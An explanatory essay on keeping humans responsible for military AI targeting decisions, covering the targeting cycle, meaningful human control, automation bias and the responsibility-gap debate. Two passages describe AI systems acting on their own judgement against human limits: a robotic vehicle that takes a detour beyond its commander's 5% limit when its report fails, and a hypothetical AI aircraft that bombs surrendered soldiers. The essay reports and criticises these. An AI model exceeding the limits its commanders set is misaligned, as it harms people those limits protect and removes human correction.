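# Keeping Humans Responsible for Critical Decisions in Military AI

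## The decisions at stake and where AI enters them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank those targets, suggest weapons and, in some weapons, trigger the attack. US officials insist that people stay in charge throughout. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal ones, as CNN's Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. But the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation.

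The dispute is mainly about four decisions: identifying a target, judging how much harm an attack would do to civilians, authorising the attack, and cancelling it. They are critical because a mistake in any of them can kill people whom the law protects. Cancellation is the easiest to overlook because a cancelled attack leaves nothing to examine, but it is a separate legal duty.

### The targeting process, step by step

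*Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides the targeting process into six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and prioritise targets and work out which weapons or other means suit each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Staff schedule attacks on targets known well in advance. Targets that emerge during operations go through a faster sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planned targets go through the same sequence shortly before the attack, when units confirm, change or cancel the earlier decisions.

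Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Software has taken over much of this work because human analysts cannot watch all the footage. Maven, the main US targeting platform, began in 2017 as an experiment in scanning drone video. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds and that adding large language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Other algorithms compare satellite images over time and flag changes, such as trucks arriving at a disused building. Airwars, a monitoring group, worked with the AI Now Institute to construct a fictional attack from technologies already in use. The resulting *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* includes a warning that such algorithms may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary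 variation.

Fixing a target, the first of the critical decisions, means establishing where and what it is. The doctrine expects this step to produce "positive identification". AI contributes object recognition, machine translation of intercepted messages, and scores for people. In the Airwars story, software uses a man's phone records, social media contacts and camera sightings to rate his likely membership of the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. An analyst who does not speak the local dialect has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The story is an illustration by critics and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how several doubtful inferences can reach a reviewer as one number.

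During tracking, sensors keep the target in view, and computer vision can follow a vehicle, a face or a way of walking from one video stream to the next. Most of the remaining judgement comes in the next step, which the doctrine calls "target". Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven weighs the available strike assets and presents a commander with options. Some states also use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the figure as one source among several, according to the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect victims of war.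 The legal check relies on the earlier identification, so if the software mistook the object two steps before, the lawyer could approve an attack on the wrong target.

Engagement means passing on the order and carrying out the strike. Identification should continue until the weapon lands, so that the attacker can still stop the attack if the situation on the ground changes. AI may steer the weapon at this stage or, in an autonomous weapon, choose what it hits. Assessment then establishes whether the strike hit and what it damaged. According to Airwars, AI has a role at this stage too. Software errors should also become apparent during assessment, and the ICRC wants developers to re-test a system whenever damage assessments show that its results fall short.

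Targeting can be fast without AI. The 2018 doctrine already allowed an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons to find and fix a target almost at once, with much shorter coordination and approval. AI changes how many candidate targets reach the approver and how much of the reasoning behind each one happens out of the approver's sight.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match a general "target profile". Such a weapon does not need AI; landmines and the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down missiles both qualify. A weapon is not autonomous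 in this sense if it only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a human has already picked.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, which a human then accepts or rejects. The system does not fire weapons itself. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf includes a human decision-maker in the definition, but adds that such systems may still lead to attacks on civilians by helping to select the wrong targets.

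The difference affects when a human must judge whether a strike is lawful. An operator using decision support considers a particular object at a particular time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore holds that commanders must judge, when the weapon is activated, whether every strike it might make, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Only tight limits on targets, area and duration make this judgement possible.

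For years the diplomatic debate concentrated on autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this focus has left the legal and operational risks of decision support neglected. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), considers human-machine interaction, legal compliance and accountability to be problems common to both, but says decision support also raises problems of its own that the weapons talks have barely explored. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. If an operator launches attacks solely on the software's output, she becomes what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", and the combined system behaves much like a slower autonomous weapon.

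### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers often describe the human role in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop when the system cannot strike until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to step in. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

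The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" carry some information, since a person whose approval is necessary can at least refuse. But they describe only the person's position, not the conditions that determine how much control it gives them. A naval officer on the loop, supervising a gun that shoots at incoming missiles over empty sea, has a narrow class of targets, few civilians to worry about and a switch that stops the gun. An operator in the loop who approves strikes in a town from a fast-moving list may have less control than that officer, even though the label implies more.

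Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, point to well-known difficulties of people who work with automated systems: poor understanding of what the system is doing, high workload, loss of awareness of the situation, and poor performance when they suddenly have to intervene. The label "human in the loop" doesn't reflect these difficulties, or the earlier choices of the programmers who set the parameters and the workers who labelled the training data. Those choices are invisible by the time the system is used, but they can determine, months in advance, what the person making the last decision gets to see. This is why people demand "meaningful" human control, which concerns understanding, time and power over the outcome.

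### Three rules that call for judgement

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that bear directly on the critical decisions.

Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian if there is doubt.

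The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also do everything feasible to call off or pause the attack once they can see that the target is not a military objective or that civilians would suffer disproportionate harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

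The ICRC argues that a human must apply these rules because they depend on context and are hard to reduce to a formula. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, and the same truck, or one of the same shape, may next carry a fleeing family. A sensor that responds to the truck's shape cannot determine whether it is a military objective. States agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons but disagree about what specific limits it imposes. The ICRC accepts that careful use of AI may reduce harm to civilians by giving commanders quicker and fuller information, but it objects to AI output displacing the human's legal decision.

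### The water tanker

In an invented case, an operator works through a machine-ranked list of possible targets, with 60 seconds for each. The software scores one vehicle as 92% likely to be a rocket carrier, and she approves the strike. The vehicle is a water tanker, and the strike kills civilians.

Five other people had a part in this. The commander authorised attacks on rocket carriers and set the pace of review. An analyst prepared the intelligence that went into the list. A developer built the software, a tester judged it fit for use, and a procurement official bought it.

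The 92% score takes longer than a minute to assess properly. If it is a true probability, about one in twelve vehicles with that score is not a rocket carrier. But it may only reflect test results. Suppose the software recognised 92% of rocket carriers in testing and wrongly flagged 8% of other trucks. If it performs the same way on 1,000 trucks, of which ten carry rockets, it will flag about nine of the ten and about 79 harmless trucks, so only about one flagged truck in ten will be a real target. The screen could show 92% in either case. War makes a misleading score more likely, because adversaries change their behaviour and, as the ICRC notes, training data can quickly stop being representative once a conflict begins.

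Even a perfect probability would cover only what the vehicle is. She would still have to find out who is standing next to it and judge whether the military advantage would justify their deaths.

A natural diagnosis is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and miss its errors, or to miss what it fails to flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses the standard division into two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as the operator did with the tanker. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert. The operator would make this error if she overlooked people queuing beside the vehicle because the software had not marked them. Pressure makes the bias worse, according to the ICRC. Polished output may do the same, according to an argument in War on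 the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference. Manson told GZERO Media about an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item.

However, one wrong approval does not establish bias. Relying on a machine is a bias only when someone relies on it more than its accuracy and the importance of the task warrant. The operator's approval fits that definition if she had other images available and ignored them. But if she had nothing to check the score against in those 60 seconds, whoever arranged the work that way is at least partly at fault, and a more sceptical operator might have done no better.

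### Four senses of "responsible"

Who, then, was responsible for the deaths? The question runs together four different things.

Causing harm is the broadest, since all six people contributed to the strike, and so did the sensor and the software. If the procurement official had bought another product, the tanker might have reached its destination, but that alone is no reason to blame the official.

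Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew or should have known and what each could have done. The operator may have done all that anyone could in a minute, but the commander set that time limit. A tester who kept quiet despite knowing that the software confused tankers with rocket carriers would deserve more blame than either.

Legal liability arises when a specific rule attaches a consequence to conduct, such as a criminal conviction for a person or a duty of reparation for a state. The Pentagon official whom Lyngaas quoted said responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. A bad result does not automatically create liability. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable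 to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it.

Accountability means that somebody must, in practice, explain what happened and face the consequences. It requires records and an institution willing to look at them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA testified at the September hearing that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians, Military Times reported. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how they reached a recommendation. In the tanker case, the approval log would carry the operator's name. She may be the only one of the six who has to answer for what happened unless someone also kept the software version, the data behind the score and the order that set the 60 seconds.

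## What makes human control meaningful

The operator who approved the strike on the water tanker was in the loop and had the power to refuse, but she lacked what Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, called "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit the group with bringing the phrase to the centre of the debate, though they note that an article on robotic warfare had already used it in 2001–02.

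The campaigners feared that armed forces would automate so many steps of an attack that the remaining human would decide nothing and nobody could be held responsible for a mistake. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human fires every shot, but without meaningful control.

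Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. First, the operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, although one attack may include several targets.

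By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats without technical training could understand the phrase and use it to discuss what humans ought to do without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. But some people see human control as a means of complying with existing law, while others see it as an additional rule, under which a weapon whose attacks met the requirements of distinction and proportionality perfectly would still be unlawful if no human controlled it. Horowitz and Scharre leave the question open. Amoroso and Tamburrini lean towards an additional rule because they hold that only a moral agent should take decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people in war, including combatants.

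### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre, then at a Washington think tank, started from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and another computer guides the missile. But unlike the person with the light bulb, the pilot combines the sensor data with what he knows about the missile, the possible targets and the general situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful.

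From such cases Horowitz and Scharre derive their own conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to have all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff who chose it, and each of them is responsible for their own part, but this reliance must not become blind trust.

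The conditions are less strict than those that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, published in 2014. The Committee wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, to think actively about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and to be able to stop it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that they could not stop a catapult stone after launching it.

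### Tracking and tracing

Even when an operator is well informed, her weapon may not do what she judges it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore ask what must connect a person's reasons to the machine's behaviour. They borrow their answer from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help, but cannot bring himself to go out, recognises the reason but cannot respond to it. The reasons a brainwashed person responds to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its interfaces and the people around it as one such mechanism, and propose two conditions it must meet.

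The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. It concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a soldier uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report children when, and only when, they were there. The weapon's behaviour must then change accordingly.

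Good test results do not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They do not rule out probabilistic systems, though users may have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

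The relevant reasons may belong to the operator, a designer, a legislator or someone else along the chain, and they need not be good ones. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon does what she wants, so the attack is under meaningful human control and she is to blame for it. Control in this sense is necessary for acceptable use but doesn't guarantee it.

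The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver who cannot react in time is still responsible for the crash because he chose to drink.

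The tracing condition requires one person to both understand the weapon's limits and recognize their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but no individual satisfies the condition. This creates a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Better records would not close the gap, because no one was both able and motivated to prevent the harm.

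### Different levels for different uses

Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing in 2019, object to any single formula for all weapons. They first say what control is for. It should work as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. It should secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. And it should ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions. How much a human has to do for these purposes depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

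- **Level 1:** a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- **Level 2:** software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
- **Level 3:** software selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
- **Level 4:** software selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override it.
- **Level 5:** software selects and attacks within goals that humans set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

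Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on every exception. Level 3 may be enough for planned targets, since humans have already chosen them and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It may also be enough in deserts or on the high seas if there are no civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 only for purely defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx, an American gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They push for a higher level of human control over weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms, because these are harder to predict.

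Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, but classifying an attack takes some care. They place an attack by missiles that divide a column of tanks among themselves at level 1 if a human picked out that particular column, even though the missiles seem to select their own targets. They do not extend this classification to a missile that searches a designated area for anything that fits its target description, because the human has not chosen what it hits.

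The level of human control is only part of the requirement. Operators must also receive information in a form they can understand and an explanation of why the machine suggests a course of action. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not provide this. They concluded that weapons that fail these conditions are incompatible with meaningful control.

### From the first line of code to the commander's order

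In all of these accounts, people other than the operator can contribute to control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* goes further and treats control as a series of judgements over the system's whole life. Developers choose the training data, the architecture and what the screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide, observe and stop it. The article contends that operators in some ways have the least control, because they may be tired or overloaded and the machine may act faster than they can. A commander may protect more civilians by confining a weapon to a small area than an operator can by having a stop button.

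In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control" and building on the commander's role. The term "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders give a weapon directives in advance, much as patients do for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result and leaves the method to subordinates, which can include machines. They argue that constant supervision slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and that militaries already assign responsibility through command. Their proposal requires machines autonomous enough to interpret a commander's intent, responsible and ethically aligned design, and two-way communication.

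Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves later. They present this as disciplined initiative, but the vehicle exceeded a human limit when no human could stop it. A weapon that did the same could kill people the commander had meant to spare, and later approval would not undo those deaths.

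They also criticize only a narrow version of control, defining meaningful human control as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene. But Horowitz and Scharre accept missiles that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly deny that the controller must be close to the attack in time or space. A commander who sets clear limits on a weapon she understands could satisfy both of these accounts without a new term for control.

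### Human agency and nominal control

In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, a talk to a UN meeting in Geneva, the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2026) defines human agency as the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. For someone who works with a military AI system, this means being able to understand and foresee what the system does, deliberate in time, and act to affect its use.

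Bode calls human control without agency nominal. Humans appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. She considers decision-support systems the best example, because an operator with the final say on every target can still be the "rubber stamp" that the ICRC describes.

The concept of agency also covers the machine's effect on the human, which a list of conditions can miss. People who hand difficult tasks to software can fall into automation bias, and they may also lose the skills they need to challenge it. An operator who judges targets well in her first week may judge them badly in her tenth, even with the same screen and the same 60 seconds to decide. A designer or commander therefore cannot establish once and for all that a system is under control.

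Bode led AutoPractices, a European research project that worked with various stakeholders on how to strengthen human agency. SIPRI published the project's map of practices, which criticises official principles on military AI as broad and often ambiguous. Bode recommends, among other measures, that operators have a chance to check the system's output against other intelligence and that they have channels for reporting problems to the people who built it.

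### The tanker and the ship's gun

These accounts lead to different conclusions in practice, for example when applied to the water tanker discussed earlier and the naval gun with an officer on the loop. The captain switches the gun to automatic on the open sea, and the officer has a few seconds to stop it from firing.

| Account | The water tanker | The ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Fails: the operator acted, but without adequate information | Unclear: passes if switching it on counts as starting one attack |
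| Informed decisions | Fails: a score alone could not show that the strike was lawful | Passes: the captain understands the weapon and the setting |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably fails, depending on what the software responded to and who understood it | Passes if the captain is well trained and the sea is clear |
| Graded levels | Fails: level 3 against an unplanned target near civilians | Passes at level 4, as an agreed defensive exception |
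| Lifecycle control | No clear verdict: shows where judgement was missing | Passes mainly through design and the captain's limits |
| Human command | Depends on the limits in the commander's order | Hardly applies: the gun cannot interpret intent |
| Human agency | Fails: control was nominal | Doubtful: the officer has only seconds |

The tanker strike fails most of the tests, but for different reasons, so the remedies differ. More time and a second image might give the operator the information that Horowitz and Scharre require. This would not be enough for Amoroso and Tamburrini, because the software would still select the target and she would only approve it. However, their levels 2 and 3 are close together. If the screen showed her the top five vehicles and let her choose one, she would formally be at level 2 even if she knew no more about any of them. Only the demand for an explanation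 would then distinguish a real choice from a change in the screen's layout.

Tracing can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the commander had seen tests in which the software often mistook tankers for rocket carriers, and accepted this for the sake of speed. By the reasoning of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the strike would then be under meaningful human control, because the system served the commander's reasons and he understood what it might do. Yet the operator would know as little as before, and the people beside the tanker would still be dead. Article 36 wanted human control both to identify the person to blame and to protect civilians. This result is acceptable for the first purpose but much less attractive for the second.

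The accounts disagree more deeply about the gun. Horowitz and Scharre use defences of this kind to test definitions because at least 30 countries had them by 2015, they had operated for decades without serious legal dispute, and a definition that excluded them would have little chance of adoption. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues instead that decades of operating these systems have quietly lowered the standard of human control that states regard as appropriate. Designers automated more and more of the work because humans were too slow to respond to low-flying missiles. The operators became supervisors who have little to do for long periods and then must understand a complicated system and decide within seconds.

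### Too strict, or too vague?

This disagreement stems from the objection that meaningful control demands more than existing weapons provide. The objection is strong against the Committee's 2014 list, which would rule out slings as well as autonomous weapons. But a weapon's long use shows only that states tolerate the level of control it allows, which may be too little. Some existing weapons were also less accepted than the objection assumes. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version of Brimstone, a British missile that searched for targets by itself, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human select the target with a laser.

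The ship's gun can be acceptable without being the standard for other weapons. Its targets are narrowly defined and the sea around it is nearly empty, so decades of experience with naval guns are little help in judging a weapon that targets trucks in a town.

Critics also call the phrase "meaningful human control" vague. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a definition it could become a pleasant slogan that only seems to solve the problem, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that engineers cannot derive design rules from it. One reply is that the vagueness let states that disagreed about autonomous weapons at least discuss human control. The UN talks have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is not much more precise. A better reply is that the law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which commanders apply to particular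 cases.

The reply only partly succeeds. A commander can judge what is feasible on the day, but the developer of a targeting screen has to decide months earlier what it will show, and someone has to set the time allowed for each review. The definitions use words such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "relevant", which don't specify how many seconds a review should take. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels come closest to usable rules, but the remaining details would have to come from experiments on how people perform under time pressure.

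### An empty last decision

Spreading control over a weapon's life cycle may lead an army to conclude that the operator's approval can be a formality, since the developer, the tester and the commander have already exercised judgement. The Dutch government once defended a "wider loop" in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that this may work for known, fixed targets, but helps little with targets that emerge during the operation. When civilians are present, the wider loop also leaves the state with a duty of care but nobody who can act on it once the weapon is active.

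The Just Security article calls operators essential and would keep their final check, while using the earlier stages to reduce the biases and overload that impair them. This is reasonable, because an operator with a misleading screen cannot make up for a badly designed system. But the article sets no minimum for what the last person must be able to do. Without one, an institution could respond to questions about a missing final judgement by pointing to the many judgements made earlier.

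How much the last person must do depends on what the earlier decisions could not settle. The captain on the open sea can settle nearly everything when he switches the gun on. In the tanker case, the commander could decide in advance to attack rocket carriers, and the tester could measure how often the software confused them with other trucks. Neither could know who would be standing next to a particular truck when the weapon arrived. Only someone looking at that moment could find out, and the operator had 60 seconds to decide and a score to base the decision on.

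## Whether AI leaves no one morally responsible

The operator in the tanker case could not have found out in 60 seconds what she was attacking, so it may be unfair to blame her for the deaths. Some philosophers argue that AI can put everyone behind a strike in the same position. The result would be a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for learning machines of all kinds. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the idea into a case against autonomous weapons. Together, their reasoning comes to this:

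1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. No human can adequately predict or control some of the things that a learning, autonomous weapon does.
3. So no human is responsible for the harm that results from those things.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for this harm.
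6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Matthias thinks societies cannot do without learning machines and must adapt their moral practice and laws to them. He does not call for a ban. Sparrow makes the claims about the machine's own responsibility and about just war.

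The argument concerns only what Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls "hard cases", in which a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) causes harm that no human intended or carelessly brought about. If a programmer had deliberately set the software to attack water tankers, the programmer would clearly be to blame.

### Machines that change after delivery

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a product between its maker and its user. The maker specifies what the product will do, which lets the user control it. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Learning machines don't fit this division because their behaviour changes in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that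 he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Makers lose more control with some techniques than with others. Engineers can read and correct the rules of an older expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network keeps learning by trial and error while in use, the tests go out of date, and it improves partly by making mistakes.

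One reply is that the makers can at least measure how often the machine goes wrong. Matthias dismisses this too quickly in a footnote, where he says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, that does not rule out errors or settle who is responsible for one. An artillery officer cannot tell which shell will stray, but she knows that some will, and if she fires near a village she is responsible for the one that hits a house. A tester who measures how often software mistakes tankers for rocket carriers gives a commander the same kind of knowledge.

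Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He says the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still of this kind. His argument therefore depends on a stronger form of autonomy, in which the machine really chooses its targets.

### The programmer, the officer and the machine

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

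The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the system may since have learned to act in ways they could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The officer who sent the aircraft accepted some risk, but if the machine chose its own target, the order influenced that choice without determining it. Holding the officer responsible would then mean punishing them for something they did not control.

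Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires real suffering. A machine that could suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. Daniel Tigard, whose work Oimann reviews, replies that people could sanction a machine by restricting its tasks or rewriting its code. That may prevent a second massacre, but the soldiers' families would hardly accept it as holding anyone responsible for the first.

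Sparrow likens the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to fully control but too immature to blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison to argue that the commander is responsible. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children committed because he gave them weapons knowing what would follow. The same reasoning applies to permissible activities such as driving. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner has some skill.

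This reply applies to an officer who has reason to expect unlawful killings, but not to one who has good evidence that the machine is reliable and then sees it do something terrible.

### What commanders accept when they deploy

Oimann points out that much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares autonomous weapons to. Lawyers such as Marco Sassòli and Patrick Nagler treat an autonomous weapon like any other weapon that kills civilians, and see no gap in responsibility because humans are responsible for their tools. Those who compare it to a soldier see a gap because soldiers make their own decisions.

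However, soldiers also have superiors, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sven Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's request. The parent starts and supervises the work, and so bears significant responsibility for the result. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann also counts among those who look to the hierarchy, argues that commanders do have control. If a commander could have withheld the weapon, and people were at risk only because she deployed it, then she controlled whether they were in danger, even if she did not control what the weapon did next.

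Himmelreich's argument addresses control but not knowledge, which the first premise also requires, and Oimann presses this point. We can fairly blame a commander only if she knew, or ought to have known, that the weapon might cause this kind of harm, and this is hard to establish for complex software. She trains her human subordinates, but other people have shaped the machine's behaviour before it reaches her. Still, a commander who doesn't know how a weapon behaves in towns is usually aware of this and can decline to use it there. Her ignorance excuses her only if she had good reason to think she understood the weapon.

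Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with opaque military AI should see themselves as its "handlers", like people who work with dogs, because this makes their responsibility for the outcome clear and traceable. Sebastian Köhler had earlier compared AI to police dogs and racehorses, but he concluded that if the humans have taken every due precaution, any remaining harm is an accident for which nobody is responsible. The comparison therefore does not settle whether anyone is responsible in such cases. It does suggest that users can be blamed only if they know the system's weaknesses, as a handler comes to know a dog's by working with it. Wood likewise expects users of AI to have the understanding and judgement that their system requires. An operator who has seen only scores on a screen may not know the system well enough to count as its handler.

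### Errors for which nobody is to blame

Suppose everyone did take proper care and the machine still killed civilians. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, and they defend the use of such weapons anyway. They start with the example of a bridge. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it falls only once in 300 years, nobody is responsible, because building for such rain would have wasted resources.

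They call the reliability that a product must have its "tolerance level". For some products, only the overall record shows whether they meet it. For example, judging whether the malaria drug Mefloquine is good enough requires knowing how often patients hallucinate after taking it, because one case proves little. If the drug meets its tolerance level, the company may still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it deserves no blame for selling a valuable product.

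For weapons, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only under the specified conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if they all did their part and the weapon still attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for the attacks on non-combatants.

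A natural objection is that an army would be protecting its own soldiers by shifting risk to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. Imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy makes some people worse off for the sake of others. Another policy removes the risk entirely for half the population and halves it for the rest. Expected deaths fall to 10, and although the benefit is unequal, nobody is worse off.

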